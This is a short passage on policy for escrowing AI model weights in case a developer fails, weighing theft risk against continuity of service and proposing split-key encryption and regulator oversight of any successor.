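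Escrow has a more serious drawback, because someone could steal any stored copy of a model's weights. The benefit to hospitals of a model that reads medical scans probably outweighs that risk, but someone who stole a model that can break into well-defended computer networks could do far more damage than the loss of the service would. The developer of such a model could encrypt the weights and divide the key between several holders, so that none of them could decrypt the file alone. Even then, customers should not have an automatic right to the weights when the company fails. A regulator could decide whether any successor was fit to receive them, and keep the service switched off until it had found one.
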